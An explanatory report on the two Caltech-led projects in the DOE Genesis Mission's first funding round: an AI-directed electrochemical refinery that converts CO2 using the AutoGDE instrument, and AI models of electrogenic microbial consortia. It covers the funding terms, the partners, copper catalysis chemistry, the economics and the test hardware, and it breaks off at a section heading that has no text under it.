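# The two Caltech-led projects in the Genesis Mission's first funding round

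## The Genesis Mission's first round and the two Caltech-led awards

In July 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) selected two projects from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for the first funding round of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with artificial intelligence (AI). Theo Agapie, a professor of chemistry, leads "AI-Enabled Electrochemical Refinery", which would let AI run an automated laboratory that turns carbon dioxide and other feedstocks into useful chemicals. Victoria Orphan, a professor of environmental science and geobiology, leads "AI-Driven Prediction of Emerging Microbial Phenotypes in Electrogenic Consortia Across Scales", which would predict how microbes that depend on one another behave in their natural surroundings. Both look like small trial projects, each with a few institutions, nine months of work and well under a million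 dollars.

### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which established the programme, on 24 November 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026). The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Berkeley Lab's *Supporting DOE's Genesis Mission*. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science and a former director of IBM Research, directs the effort.

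The Department of Energy (DOE) divides the work into three parts on its programme page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The first is a list of national science and technology challenges, which had 26 entries when DOE first published it in February 2026. The second is a shared computing platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific datasets. The third brings in companies and universities, partly through the Genesis Mission Consortium, a public-private partnership whose members intend to contribute computing power, AI services and expertise. Research teams do not have to join the consortium to apply for funding.

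DOE's chief of staff, Carl Coe, called the Genesis Mission "on par with" the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. The White House spoke of $5 billion in federal commitments, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). That is about 17 times the money in the call for proposals that the two Caltech teams answered.

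### The call and the response

The Department of Energy (DOE) issued that call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), on 17 March 2026. Six DOE offices offered a total of $293.76 million for 21 topics, each divided into narrower focus areas. Seventeen topics came from the national challenges, and four concerned needs of the platform, such as cybersecurity. Applicants for the smaller grants had until 28 April to apply and had to choose a single focus area. A university could lead only one application in each focus area. A researcher could lead only one in the whole competition, so these were the only applications Agapie and Orphan could lead.

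DOE normally receives a few hundred replies to a major research call, but this one drew roughly 5,000 submissions, Coe said in June 2026. On 22 July the department announced 278 selections, about one for every 18 submissions. That ratio is rough because Coe gave a round number and "submissions" may include preliminary letters for the larger grants as well as full applications, but the round was very competitive even after a generous correction.

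Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). National laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Companies are much more common as partners than as leaders. They make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, more than the 142 universities.

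The 278 projects vary in size. The largest, a nuclear energy project called Prometheus at Idaho National Laboratory, is a three-year Phase II award of $60 million. On 8 October, DOE added 12 more Phase II awards, worth $159 million in total, and six more Phase I projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The AI company LILA Sciences, the refinery's industrial partner, calls the project a Phase I award in *Powering American Science* (2026). Orphan's project is probably also Phase I, though the evidence is slightly less direct. Caltech describes both projects as selected for "first-round funding" without distinguishing between them by size, and DOE had said that it expected most of the 2026 awards to be Phase I.

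### What a Phase I project is

A Phase I project receives between $500,000 and $750,000 and lasts nine months. In that time, the team must build and demonstrate one research workflow that uses AI and measure whether AI improves on conventional methods. DOE calls such an improvement "AI advantage". Some teams will then go on to Phase II, a larger three-year project, while funding for the others will end.

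DOE does not accept a single institution working alone. Partners must come from at least two of three groups:

- DOE's national laboratories and its scientific user facilities (large instruments that outside researchers can book)
- industry
- universities, non-profit organisations and others

Both Caltech-led teams include members from all three groups, which is more than the rule requires. This will matter if they apply for Phase II, where DOE expects every team to include both a national laboratory and a company.

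DOE pays its national laboratories directly, under their existing contracts, and does not allow a university to pass the money on to them. A company must cover at least 20% of its own research costs from non-federal sources. DOE envisions that all the companies on a team could together receive up to 20% of the requested budget, or $150,000 of a $750,000 project. A partner may also take part without DOE money if it makes an intellectual contribution. The list of partners therefore does not show how a project divides its budget, and any sum later listed for Caltech could be less than the project's total.

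These are modest amounts for laboratory science. Three-quarters of a million dollars, shared among three or four institutions, will not pay for many new instruments or long field campaigns. The refinery team plans to start from an existing instrument and its past data, and the microbial team from its own datasets and decades of work on the same organisms. DOE has also promised the selected teams access to the Genesis Mission's platform, including software for building AI agents (AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal, using tools or instruments), AI models from industry partners and time on supercomputers. In return, it expects teams to put their data and models on the platform, where practical, so that other authorised users can find and reuse them.

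### Where the two projects sit in DOE's programme

The proposed refinery is an automated laboratory built around a Caltech instrument called AutoGDE, not an industrial plant. An AI agent would choose and run electrochemical experiments, which use electricity to drive chemical reactions, to search for good reaction conditions and so find better ways of making chemicals.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a partner in the project, lists it under the challenge "Reenvisioning Advanced Manufacturing & Industrial Productivity". DOE framed that challenge around the gap between a scientific discovery and a marketable product. In one focus area, "Agentic AI-Driven Chemical Manufacturing", DOE seeks AI agents that can reason, work with digital twins (computer models of particular physical systems) and direct self-driving chemical laboratories. The refinery fits nearly every part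 of that description, but the link is an inference because neither Caltech nor its partners have said which focus area the team applied under.

If the refinery applied under the chemical manufacturing area, DOE wants it to go beyond a well-automated instrument and develop new processes, catalysts and reactions that will affect the production of "large-scale critical chemical building blocks". A self-driving electrochemistry laboratory might seem to fit better under "Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories", where Berkeley Lab lists a different set of projects, including a closed-loop catalysis project at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory.

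Orphan's project aims to build models that predict what interdependent microbes do in a given environment, using much more than a list of their genes. In the project's title, phenotype means what an organism does and looks like in given conditions, as opposed to its genotype, the genes it carries. Consortia are physically associated groups of different microbial species that depend on one another, and electrogenic ones can move electrons out of their cells to a partner, a mineral or an electrode. The project centres on ANME, single-celled archaea that consume methane without oxygen alongside partner bacteria.

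DOE's Biological and Environmental Research programme selected 58 projects in July across six challenges. *The Genesis Mission*, the DOE Office of Science's August 2026 summary of these projects, lists Orphan's under the challenge "Scaling the Biotechnology Revolution", in the focus area "Genotype to Phenotype". The three other projects in that focus area cover sorghum as an energy crop, AI models for engineering metabolism, and, in a project from West Virginia University, networks of interactions in microbiomes.

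The project fits the technical aims of its focus area well, but fits the area's stated purpose more loosely. DOE asked for models that combine genetic, metabolic and environmental data, need less data than present ones, and work directly in field settings. Such models suit microbes that live in groups, many of which nobody can grow in a laboratory. But DOE's stated purpose was domestic production of fuels, chemicals and materials from microbes and crops, and methane-consuming archaea in places without oxygen are only loosely related to that. Orphan bases her case for practical value on the electron transfer, whose key features she says could help in developing nanomaterials or synthetic microbial systems with similar electrical properties. She adds that other researchers could use the same modelling approach to combine different kinds of microbial data.

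### Partners and people

Caltech's announcement names the people on both teams. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Research Projects* adds that Christopher Henry is Argonne's principal investigator on the microbial project. The table gives a person's task only if one of the institutions has stated it.

| Project | Institution | Named people | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrochemical refinery | Caltech | Theo Agapie | Project lead |
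| | | Joel Haber | Leads the group that developed AutoGDE |
| | | Kara Fong, Karthish Manthiram, Jonas Peters | Investigators; individual tasks not stated |
| | | John Gregoire | Investigator; on leave from Caltech as chief autonomous science officer at LILA Sciences |
| | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Adam Weber | Will build the digital twins |
| | LILA Sciences | Faezeh Habib Zadeh | Senior scientist; individual task not stated. The company supplies the machine-learning algorithm |
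| Microbial prediction | Caltech | Victoria Orphan | Project lead |
| | Argonne National Laboratory | Christopher Henry | Argonne's principal investigator; modelling |
| | University of Georgia | Christof Meile | Modelling |
| | Dayhoff Labs | Joshua Goldford | Scientist at the company, which supplies an AI pipeline for gene annotation (assigning likely functions to genes) |

In both projects, a company with a personal tie to Caltech provides a central part of the AI. Goldford is a former Caltech postdoctoral scholar. Gregoire's position is more unusual, because Caltech counts him among its investigators while he holds a senior post at LILA. Such ties are common in university science and probably help a nine-month project start quickly. But Gregoire's dual role also means that a LILA executive will help assess how well LILA's system performs, which is a reason to publish the results and the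 data behind them.

LILA has two other projects in the round. One, with Northwestern University and Argonne, is easy to confuse with the refinery. It will work on turning captured carbon into ethylene by electrochemistry, and then into polyethylene, a common plastic. LILA does not name Caltech as a partner on that project. The other, with the National Laboratory of the Rockies, concerns semiconductors.

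Caltech says that it leads only the two projects in the table, but that its faculty are named investigators on "several" Genesis Mission projects led by other institutions. Those projects cover subjects from new physics to network traffic.

### Selected, but not necessarily funded

DOE called the 278 projects "awards" in its July announcement, but warned at the foot of the same page that selection for negotiation is "not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding". DOE and the applicants negotiate terms after selection, and DOE may cancel the talks and withdraw the selection for any reason until it provides funding. The biology programme repeated the warning in August, in a document headed "2026 Genesis Mission Awards" on most of its pages. Berkeley Lab introduces its list of partner projects, which includes the refinery, with the words "Pending final funding agreements".

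The partners' announcements are good evidence that the projects were selected, but not that any agreement was signed. On 22 July, the day DOE made the selections public, LILA wrote that it had earned Phase I awards. Chemical Online's *Caltech Joins The Genesis Mission* (2026) carries a version of Caltech's release with the same date and an added line saying that representatives of both teams had been invited to a Genesis Mission summit in Washington that day.

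DOE's October announcement put the first-year total at 297 projects. The 278 selected in July and the 18 new ones add up to 296, so the department had evidently dropped few, if any, of the July selections from its count. The total doesn't show which agreements DOE has signed.

As of early December 2026, no public source has been found that confirms DOE has finalised either Caltech-led award or gives an exact amount for either project. Caltech, LILA, Berkeley Lab and Argonne give no figures, nor does the biology programme's list. DOE set a range of $500,000 to $750,000 for every Phase I project. Any delay in finalising the awards would matter in practice because Phase I teams that want to continue must apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026, less than five months after DOE announced their selection.

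## The chemistry behind the electrochemical refinery

A petroleum refinery uses heat to separate crude oil and break its molecules into fuels and chemical raw materials. The Caltech-led team wants to make similar products with electricity, starting from carbon dioxide (CO2). LILA uses "electrochemical refinery" to mean a closed-loop discovery platform, in which software analyses each result, then chooses and starts the next experiment itself.

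Engineers usually design an electrolyser, a device that drives a chemical reaction with an electric current, around one reaction, such as splitting water. They choose a catalyst, a membrane and operating conditions for that reaction, then change them as little as possible. The refinery would instead use one instrument to test different combinations of feedstocks, electrolytes (liquids that conduct electricity by moving ions) and operating conditions, and to search for good ways to make different products. There are more than 10 billion possible combinations. According to Caltech, the team will start from data on turning CO2 into chemicals such as ethylene and ethanol, and will later move on to compounds that contain nitrogen or sulfur.

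### How copper turns carbon dioxide into ethylene and ethanol

Ethylene is the raw material for polyethylene and many other plastics, and ethanol is a fuel and a solvent. Each molecule of either contains two carbon atoms, so a cell has to join two molecules of CO2 and remove most or all of their oxygen. This happens at the cathode, the electrode that supplies electrons:

- Ethylene: 2CO₂ + 8H₂O + 12e⁻ → C₂H₄ + 12OH⁻
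- Ethanol: 2CO₂ + 9H₂O + 12e⁻ → C₂H₅OH + 12OH⁻

Water can also react there without any CO2, which wastes electricity on hydrogen:

- Hydrogen: 2H₂O + 2e⁻ → H₂ + 2OH⁻

At the other electrode, the anode, hydroxide ions (OH⁻) usually give up electrons and form oxygen and water.

*Membrane-Electrode Assemblies for Electrochemical Reduction of CO2 to Ethylene* (Ertugrul, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models a copper cell that makes hydrogen, carbon monoxide (CO), formic acid, ethylene, ethanol and propanol. The standard potentials of all six reactions lie within 0.2 volts of one another, so voltage alone can't select one product. A cell with enough voltage to make ethylene quickly can also make the others, and the mix depends on how fast each reaction runs on the catalyst. Hydrogen has an advantage because making it takes only two electrons and no bond between carbon atoms.

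Copper is the usual catalyst because it is the only metal that, in water-based electrolytes, makes useful amounts of products with two or more carbon atoms. Yoshio Hori and his colleagues discovered in the 1980s that it could make ethylene and methane. Copper can make at least 16 products, according to Watkins's 2024 Caltech doctoral thesis, *Organic Films at the Electrode-Electrolyte Interface in CO2 Reduction*.

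The review *Engineering Organic Molecule–Copper Interfaces for Selective C2+ Production in CO2 Electroreduction* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reaction sequence on copper. A CO2 molecule takes up electrons and hydrogen on the surface, loses water and becomes CO, still attached to the metal. Gold and silver hold CO so weakly that it leaves as the final product. Nickel and platinum hold it so strongly that it blocks the surface. Copper holds it just long enough for two neighbouring CO molecules to join, and more electrons and hydrogen then turn the pair into ethylene, ethanol or another two-carbon product. A CO molecule that takes up hydrogen before joining another can become methane instead.

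The calculated energy barrier to joining two CO molecules depends on which face of the copper crystal they are on. It is 0.33 electronvolts on the Cu(100) face and 0.68 on Cu(111). An ordinary piece of copper exposes several faces, so several reactions run at once. The mix of products also changes with the current. *Characterizing CO2 Reduction Catalysts on Gas Diffusion Electrodes* reports that copper on gas diffusion electrodes (porous electrodes that bring a gas, a liquid electrolyte and a catalyst together) produced hydrogen, CO and formate at 10 milliamps (mA) per square centimetre. Methane, ethylene and ethanol appeared at 50 mA, and the mix shifted further towards ethylene above that.

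Chemists broadly agree that attached CO is the branching point, since they regularly detect it on working electrodes. They agree less about the steps that follow. The most widely accepted route to two-carbon products is that two CO molecules join directly, but Watkins points out that calculations with different settings give very different answers, and experimenters rarely observe the later intermediates.

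### Four measures that pull against each other

Researchers judge a cell mainly by these measures:

- **Current density** is the current divided by the area of the electrode. It sets how fast the cell can work.
- **Faradaic efficiency** is the share of the electric charge passed that ends up in a given product.
- **Selectivity** is how strongly the cell favours one product over the others.
- **Durability** is how long the cell keeps performing.

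Many papers measure selectivity by Faradaic efficiency, but the two can differ a lot. Suppose half of the charge goes into ethylene and half into hydrogen. An ethylene molecule takes 12 electrons and a hydrogen molecule takes two, so the cell makes six molecules of hydrogen for every one of ethylene.

The formula for Faradaic efficiency is FE = nFr/I, where n is the number of electrons per molecule, r is the number of moles of product made per second, and I is the total current. F is Faraday's constant, the charge on one mole of electrons, or 96,485 coulombs. The same relation, Faraday's law, gives the output of a cell. Take one square centimetre of electrode at 200 mA and a Faradaic efficiency of 50% for ethylene, over one hour:

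1. The charge passed is 0.2 amps × 3,600 seconds = 720 coulombs.
2. Half of it, 360 coulombs, goes into ethylene. That is 360 ÷ 96,485 = 0.00373 moles of electrons.
3. Each ethylene molecule needs 12 electrons, so the cell makes 0.000311 moles of ethylene.
4. A mole of ethylene weighs 28.05 grams, so the output is about 8.7 milligrams.

At this rate, a five-square-centimetre laboratory cell would make about 44 milligrams of ethylene an hour. Making one tonne a day would require nearly 480 square metres of electrode. At a plausible 3 volts, the cell would use about 69 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of ethylene.

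To lower that cost, a designer wants high Faradaic efficiency and low voltage, but these goals often conflict. When Ertugrul and colleagues cut the copper's active surface area to a tenth in their model, the Faradaic efficiency for ethylene rose by 7%, but the cell needed 150 millivolts more to carry the same current. Both effects occur because each part of the smaller surface has to carry more current, which takes a higher voltage, and a higher voltage favours ethylene. Some changes improve both efficiency and voltage. Halving the thickness of the catalyst layer raised the Faradaic efficiency by 2% and lowered the voltage by 40 millivolts.

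Making an electrode more durable can make it less conductive. *Through-Plane Conductive Hydrophobic Electrodes for CO2 Electrolysis to Ethylene* (Krall, Marufu et al., 2026) compares the two common kinds of support for a copper catalyst. Carbon supports conduct electricity well, but water eventually floods their pores and keeps CO2 from the catalyst. Supports of expanded PTFE, the polymer in Teflon, keep water out but conduct poorly, which raises the voltage. Ethanol, a desirable product, makes flooding more likely because it lowers the surface tension of the liquid.

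Krall and colleagues also changed the pressure in the cell. At 30 pounds per square inch, the cell made less of every gas, and liquid products were expected to take their place. At 10 pounds per square inch, it made more ethylene and CO, but also more hydrogen. Tuning one setting at a time can easily miss the best combination, which supports LILA's plan to optimise selectivity, efficiency and durability together.

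### Organic coatings on copper

The refinery's starting data come from experiments on metal catalysts with organic coatings, which Agapie and Jonas Peters have studied for years. To make a coating, chemists dissolve an organic salt in the electrolyte and apply a voltage. The molecules pick up electrons at the surface of a copper catalyst, link together and form a thin, insoluble film that still lets CO2 and water through.

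In one experiment from their groups, a coating shifted the balance of products, which changing the metal barely did. In 2021 Yungchieh Lai, Nicholas Watkins and colleagues tested pure copper and 14 alloys of copper with cobalt, indium, manganese or zinc, some of them with a coating. Watkins describes the work in his thesis. An automated system ran the cells and analysed the products for 137 combinations of alloy, voltage and coating. Without a coating, the output of methane and the output of products with two or more carbon atoms rose and fell almost perfectly together (a correlation of 0.99). Changing the alloy changed the catalyst's activity but barely changed the ratio between the two. With the coating, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the balance shifted away from methane. In the best case, a coated alloy with 15% zinc, 96% of the attached CO went on to form products with two or more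 carbon atoms.

An automated search could have tried thousands of these alloys without finding one that broke the link. But the currents in the experiment were at most 15 mA per square centimetre, and the link may not hold at industrial rates.

The groups used a similar automated system to study the effect of heat. Warmth speeds up most reactions, but warm water holds less CO2, so heating the whole cell can leave the catalyst short of CO2. In *Electrode Surface Heating with Organic Films Improves CO2 Reduction Kinetics on Copper*, Watkins, Lai and colleagues (2024) therefore put a small heater under the copper and pumped cool electrolyte over the top. With the surface at 60°C, the electrolyte was at 36°C inside the cell and about 27°C when it left.

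On bare copper, heating sped up the production of both hydrogen and carbon products, and the results were hard to interpret. On coated copper, heating had a clear benefit up to 60°C. At that temperature, 44% of the charge went into products with two or more carbon atoms, and an unheated cell needed about 0.1 volts more to make them at the same rate. Above 60°C the benefit faded, perhaps because the film peeled off or the copper changed its structure.

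The clean data also let the researchers estimate the activation energy, the barrier that the reaction has to overcome, at 1.0 ± 0.2 electronvolts. Earlier estimates were about half that, but they had mixed the barrier with the effect of the voltage. The new estimate is probably the study's most valuable result, since such numbers can be used directly in a physical model of the cell. The experiment made chemicals only on a tiny scale. Its highest current into these products was 6.6 mA per square centimetre, a thirtieth of the total current in the worked example.

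A group in Berlin has independently reproduced the effect of one of the Caltech coatings. In *Organic Thin Films Enable Retaining the Oxidation State of Copper Catalysts* (2024), Peng, Zhan and colleagues grew a film about 12 nanometres thick on copper foil. The Faradaic efficiency for ethylene rose from 16% on bare foil to 45% on coated foil, and to 64% when they also dissolved some of the coating's starting material in the electrolyte.

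Why it happens is much less certain, and the published explanations include these:

- The film keeps water away from the copper and CO close to it, so less hydrogen forms and more CO molecules pair up. Watkins and colleagues favour this account.
- The coating salt reshapes the copper surface into tiny cubes. An earlier paper from the Agapie and Peters groups proposed this for the coating that Peng and colleagues tested.
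- The film protects some copper in an oxidised form, Cu⁺, which helps CO molecules join. Peng and colleagues found that 13% of the copper in the surface layer they measured was still Cu⁺ after an hour under a coating, and almost none without one.
- The film passes electrons to the attached molecules. In a family of coatings made from pyridinium salts, ethylene production peaked at a middling tendency to donate electrons, according to *Recent Advances in Interface Engineering for Electrocatalytic CO2 Reduction Reaction*.

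Peng and colleagues have good evidence against the second explanation, at least for their samples, because they watched the surface with an atomic force microscope during the reaction and saw no reshaping. Their case for Cu⁺ is also fairly strong, because performance declined as the Cu⁺ disappeared, even though the film was still there. But they prepared their electrodes differently from the Caltech groups, and several of these mechanisms could operate at once.

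The coating matters for the refinery idea because it can change the product without changing the metal. *Molecular tuning boosts asymmetric C-C coupling for CO conversion to acetate* reports that a pyridine-based coating on copper oxide sends more than 60% of the charge into acetate when the feed is CO. *Enhanced Electrochemical CO2 Reduction to Formate on Poly(4-vinylpyridine)-Modified Copper and Gold Electrodes* describes a different polymer that favours formate. If chemists can't yet predict which coating will favour which product, testing many of them is sensible.

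### Adding nitrogen and sulfur

A cell can turn CO2 and water only into products made of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, but many valuable chemicals also contain nitrogen. *Electrochemical Approach to Organonitrogen Compounds via C–N Coupling* (Liu, Wei and Zhu, 2025) lists amino acids, medicines and farm chemicals among the compounds with carbon–nitrogen bonds, and says that the usual ways of forming those bonds often need precious metals and harsh conditions.

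Caltech says only that the algorithm will eventually handle "nitrogen- and sulfur-containing precursors". It hasn't named the precursors or the products. The published work of Karthish Manthiram, one of the project's investigators, gives some idea of the nitrogen chemistry the team knows. He has worked on making ammonia from nitrogen gas with the help of lithium. The cell first deposits lithium metal on the cathode. The lithium reacts with nitrogen to form lithium nitride, which breaks the very strong bond between the two nitrogen atoms. A source of hydrogen ions in the electrolyte then turns the nitride into ammonia and releases the lithium to start again. Overall, each nitrogen molecule takes up six electrons:

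- Ammonia: N₂ + 6H⁺ + 6e⁻ → 2NH₃

In 2021 Manthiram and his collaborators published a closed-loop approach to designing the electrolyte for this reaction, so he has some experience with how the refinery works. At Caltech, Klein (2026) studied a titanium-mediated version of the reaction in *Development and Exploration of Electrochemical Cascades for Titanium-Mediated Nitrogen Reduction to Ammonia*.

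The lithium route also shows how hard it may be to build one platform for every reaction. Lithium metal reacts violently with water, so chemists run this reaction in organic solvents, while the coated-copper experiments use water and potassium bicarbonate. A team could not switch between the two by changing only the gas supply.

It would be easier to add a nitrogen compound to the carbon chemistry that copper already catalyses. *Formation of carbon–nitrogen bonds in carbon monoxide electrolysis* (2019) describes a cell fed with carbon monoxide and ammonia. Carbon monoxide on the copper surface forms ketene, a reactive two-carbon intermediate. If hydroxide reacts with the ketene, the product is acetate. If ammonia reacts with it first, the product is acetamide, which contains a carbon–nitrogen bond. Selectivity for acetamide reached nearly 40%, and replacing ammonia with related compounds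 called amines gave a series of similar products. This is close to what a refinery needs, which is to make different products from the same reaction by changing the feed.

Other reactions use the anode. Meng, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Electrosynthesis of formamide from methanol and ammonia under ambient conditions*, made formamide on platinum with a Faradaic efficiency of 40% at 100 mA per square centimetre. The review *Pushing C–N bond formation in water* describes a copper electrode that turns nitrite into ammonia while it acts as a cathode, then releases copper ions when the current reverses. These ions attach the ammonia to a carbon compound.

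These are some of the better results, but low Faradaic efficiency and poor selectivity are still problems for the field as a whole, according to *Recent advances in the application of transition metal-based catalysts* (2026). Sulfur may be even harder to deal with because it binds strongly to copper, so a sulfur compound in the feed could alter the catalyst during an experiment. An automated instrument would have to distinguish poor results caused by the recipe from those caused by a damaged electrode.

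### The case against, and the replies

The chemical industry already makes ethylene cheaply, and the US market price is about $1,000 a tonne. Steam crackers, which heat ethane, propane or naphtha until the molecules break apart, supply almost all of the more than 200 million tonnes the world uses each year, according to *Decarbonization of Steam Cracking for Clean Olefins Production* (2025).

Electricity is the largest cost of the electrochemical route. Ertugrul and colleagues, including Adam Weber of the refinery project, calculated that at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, their basic design running at a moderate current would use $1,288 of electricity per tonne of ethylene. Their best cell, with copper particles coated in a polymer called Nafion, would lower the electricity cost to $761 per tonne and the total cost to $1,135. Selling the ethanol that the cell also makes would lower the total to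 $746 per tonne of ethylene and ethanol combined.

That looks competitive mainly because of the assumed price of electricity. At 2 cents, the combined figure rises to $1,189. The paper cites a DOE estimate of 3 cents for solar power in 2025, and the price is projected to reach 1 cent some time after 2035. At 3 cents, the best cell would use about $2,280 of electricity per tonne of ethylene, more than twice ethylene's market price.

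In principle, the cells could use much less electricity. Based on the standard potentials, a perfect cell would need about 1.14 volts and 13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or roughly $390 a tonne at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cell in the worked example uses five times as much electricity. Chemists can also replace the oxygen reaction at the anode with one that needs less energy and makes something they can sell. *Prospects towards Paired Electrolysis at Industrial Currents* (2025) covers this approach and cites work that pairs CO2 with glycerol, a by-product of biodiesel. The benefit would shrink if large-scale production flooded the market for the second product.

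A second objection is that the process loses much of its CO2 to carbonate. Making one ethylene molecule from two CO2 molecules also produces 12 hydroxide ions. Every two hydroxide ions can convert one CO2 molecule to carbonate, so the 12 can tie up six more CO2 molecules. At that rate, only a quarter of the CO2 consumed ends up in the product. The carbonate crosses the membrane to the anode, where it turns back into CO2 and mixes with the oxygen. In the model by Ertugrul and colleagues, which covers a mixture of products, the cell used at most 24.6% of its CO2 productively in the basic design and 32% with better components.

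The lost CO2 can be recovered. Ertugrul and colleagues cite an estimate that separating it and purifying the liquid products would add only about 10% to the total cost. Another option is to run the cell in acid, which turns carbonate back into CO2 near the catalyst. Acid normally favours hydrogen production and corrodes copper, but coatings may help with both problems. Watkins reports films that resist corrosion even at pH 1, and his group ran a coated gas diffusion electrode for five hours at 100 mA per square centimetre, starting in phosphoric acid.

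Five hours is very short compared with the thousands of hours a chemical plant runs each year. Krall and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Siemens Energy and TotalEnergies, collected results from larger cells. The table shows three of these results beside the team's own. Energy efficiency in the table is the share of the electrical energy that ends up stored in the ethylene.

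| Electrode area | Length of test | Faradaic efficiency for ethylene | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm² | 12 hours | 48% | 23.6% |
| 100 cm² | 200 hours | 55% | 18.8% |
| 100 cm² (Krall and colleagues) | 8 hours | about 33% at best | 15% for 4 hours |
| 800 cm² | 240 hours | 26% | 6.4% |

The largest cell was also the least efficient, although it differed from the others in other ways besides size. When Krall and colleagues took their cells apart after testing, they found that much of the catalyst had come off the electrode. They also cite a more encouraging result on lifetime, a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues that ran at high current for over a month. Still, no cell in the table comes close to combining the efficiency and lifetime that a factory would need.

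Cheap, clean electricity would not guarantee an electrochemical process an advantage either, because steam crackers could use it too. *Decarbonization of Steam Cracking* proposes gradually converting existing crackers to electric heating. An electrochemical process would then have to compete with a cleaner version of a technology that industry knows well.

The refinery could be useful without beating steam cracking. Ethylene is a good test case because chemists know it well, and the same methods might work better for compounds that sell in smaller amounts at higher prices, such as those containing nitrogen. Agapie talks about "making new compounds" as well as changing the economics of existing ones. But the DOE focus area that the team probably applied under emphasizes bulk chemicals, for which the cost of electricity matters most.

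## The automated test cell and its digital twin

The refinery team would get its measurements from AutoGDE, which runs small electrochemical cells with little human help. LILA also plans to train its AI on computational data, presumably from the digital twins that Adam Weber will build. Errors in either source would affect the AI's choices.

### Why the electrode has to be porous

The simplest way to test a catalyst is to put a flat piece of it in water that contains dissolved CO2. This works only at low currents, because CO2 dissolves poorly and moves slowly through water. The liquid next to a flat electrode is nearly still, and CO2 has to diffuse across 60 to 160 micrometres of it to reach the metal, as Weng, Bell and Weber (2018) explain in *Modeling gas-diffusion electrodes for CO2 reduction*. The largest current that this supply can support is:

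i = nFDc/δ

Here n is the number of electrons per CO2 molecule, F is Faraday's constant, D is the diffusion coefficient of CO2 in water (1.91 × 10⁻⁵ square centimetres per second), c is the concentration of dissolved CO2 (about 33 millimoles per litre), and δ is the thickness of the still layer. When δ is 100 micrometres, the limit is about 12 mA per square centimetre for carbon monoxide, which takes two electrons per CO2 molecule, and about 36 mA per square centimetre for ethylene, which takes six. The limit is lower in real cells because hydroxide ions from the reaction consume some of the CO2 before it reaches the electrode.

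A gas diffusion electrode (GDE) has a porous, water-repellent support at the back, made of either PTFE-treated carbon or PTFE alone. CO2 gas passes through the support's dry pores to a thin catalyst layer on the front, which touches the electrolyte. By 2018, cells with GDEs had reached 360 mA per square centimetre.

Weng and colleagues attribute this improvement to a thin film of electrolyte that covers the working catalyst. The CO2 still dissolves before it reacts, but has a much shorter distance to travel. One version of their model has a film 10 nanometres thick, 10,000 times thinner than the layer in the calculation above. Many researchers instead credit a "triple-phase interface", where the catalyst would take CO2 straight from the gas, but Weng and colleagues think this is probably wrong. At 20°C and atmospheric pressure, a litre of CO2 gas holds 42 millimoles, only about 30% more than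 a litre of water can dissolve, so concentration can't explain a tenfold rise in current. The reaction also needs water and dissolved ions.

The pores therefore have to hold the right amount of electrolyte. Filling a pore completely slows the CO2 down again, but a completely dry pore is useless because ions can't reach the catalyst inside it.

### A run on AutoGDE

Joel Haber's High-Throughput Experimentation group developed the instrument. Automated testing of this kind at Caltech goes back to the Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis, a DOE research centre that Caltech led from 2010 to 2021 with Berkeley Lab as a leading partner. Agapie, Gregoire, Haber, Peters and Weber, who make up much of the refinery team, all contributed to it. According to the *Final Science Report of the Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis (JCAP)*, by Amashukeli, Atwater and colleagues, the centre's small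 automated reactors ran CO2 experiments at roughly 10 to 100 times the usual rate, with a moderate loss in the quality of product detection.

Its successor, the Liquid Sunlight Alliance (LiSA), is also funded by DOE and led by Caltech. Haber leads LiSA's team for foundational processes. Another Genesis Mission project, on how certain catalysts work, builds on LiSA's research, according to Caltech's *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026).

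Automated GDE testing was harder than automated testing in liquid, because researchers normally build a GDE cell by hand from gaskets and screws. Jones, Lai and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors include Haber and Gregoire, describe AutoGDE in *Accelerated screening of gas diffusion electrodes for carbon dioxide reduction* and knew of no comparable hardware at the time. A run goes like this:

1. A person cuts an electrode from a coated sheet with a laser and pushes it into a plastic holder. The electrode is an octagon about 8 millimetres across, slightly too big for its hole, so friction keeps it in place. Small circles fell out and large ones folded.
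2. The person puts the holder on the instrument and connects two liquid tubes and a wire.
3. A motor presses the upper part of the cell, which contains the other electrode and a membrane, onto the holder with a force of about 200 newtons. A piston then pushes the electrode up against a metal contact ring. If a force sensor shows that the cell hasn't sealed, the software alerts the user.
4. A pump creates a vacuum behind the electrode. Trapped air leaves through the pores and electrolyte flows in to wet the catalyst, but the water-repellent support stops it from going any further. This replaces one of the trickiest parts of the manual procedure.
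5. CO2 flows behind the electrode at 3 millilitres a minute, and the instrument applies a voltage.
6. The gas carries products such as ethylene and hydrogen to a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules and their fragments by mass. The gas has to travel through about 2 millilitres of tubing, so the readings lag the reaction by about 40 seconds.
7. Air pushes the used electrolyte into a vial for later analysis, and a pump refills the cell for the next test.

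The mass spectrometer can't measure carbon monoxide reliably in a stream of CO2, because it breaks up CO2 and one of the fragments has the same mass as carbon monoxide. This is a serious gap because the chemistry on copper branches at attached carbon monoxide, and knowing how much carbon monoxide escapes would help explain why a cell makes too little ethylene.

### What the 2024 tests found

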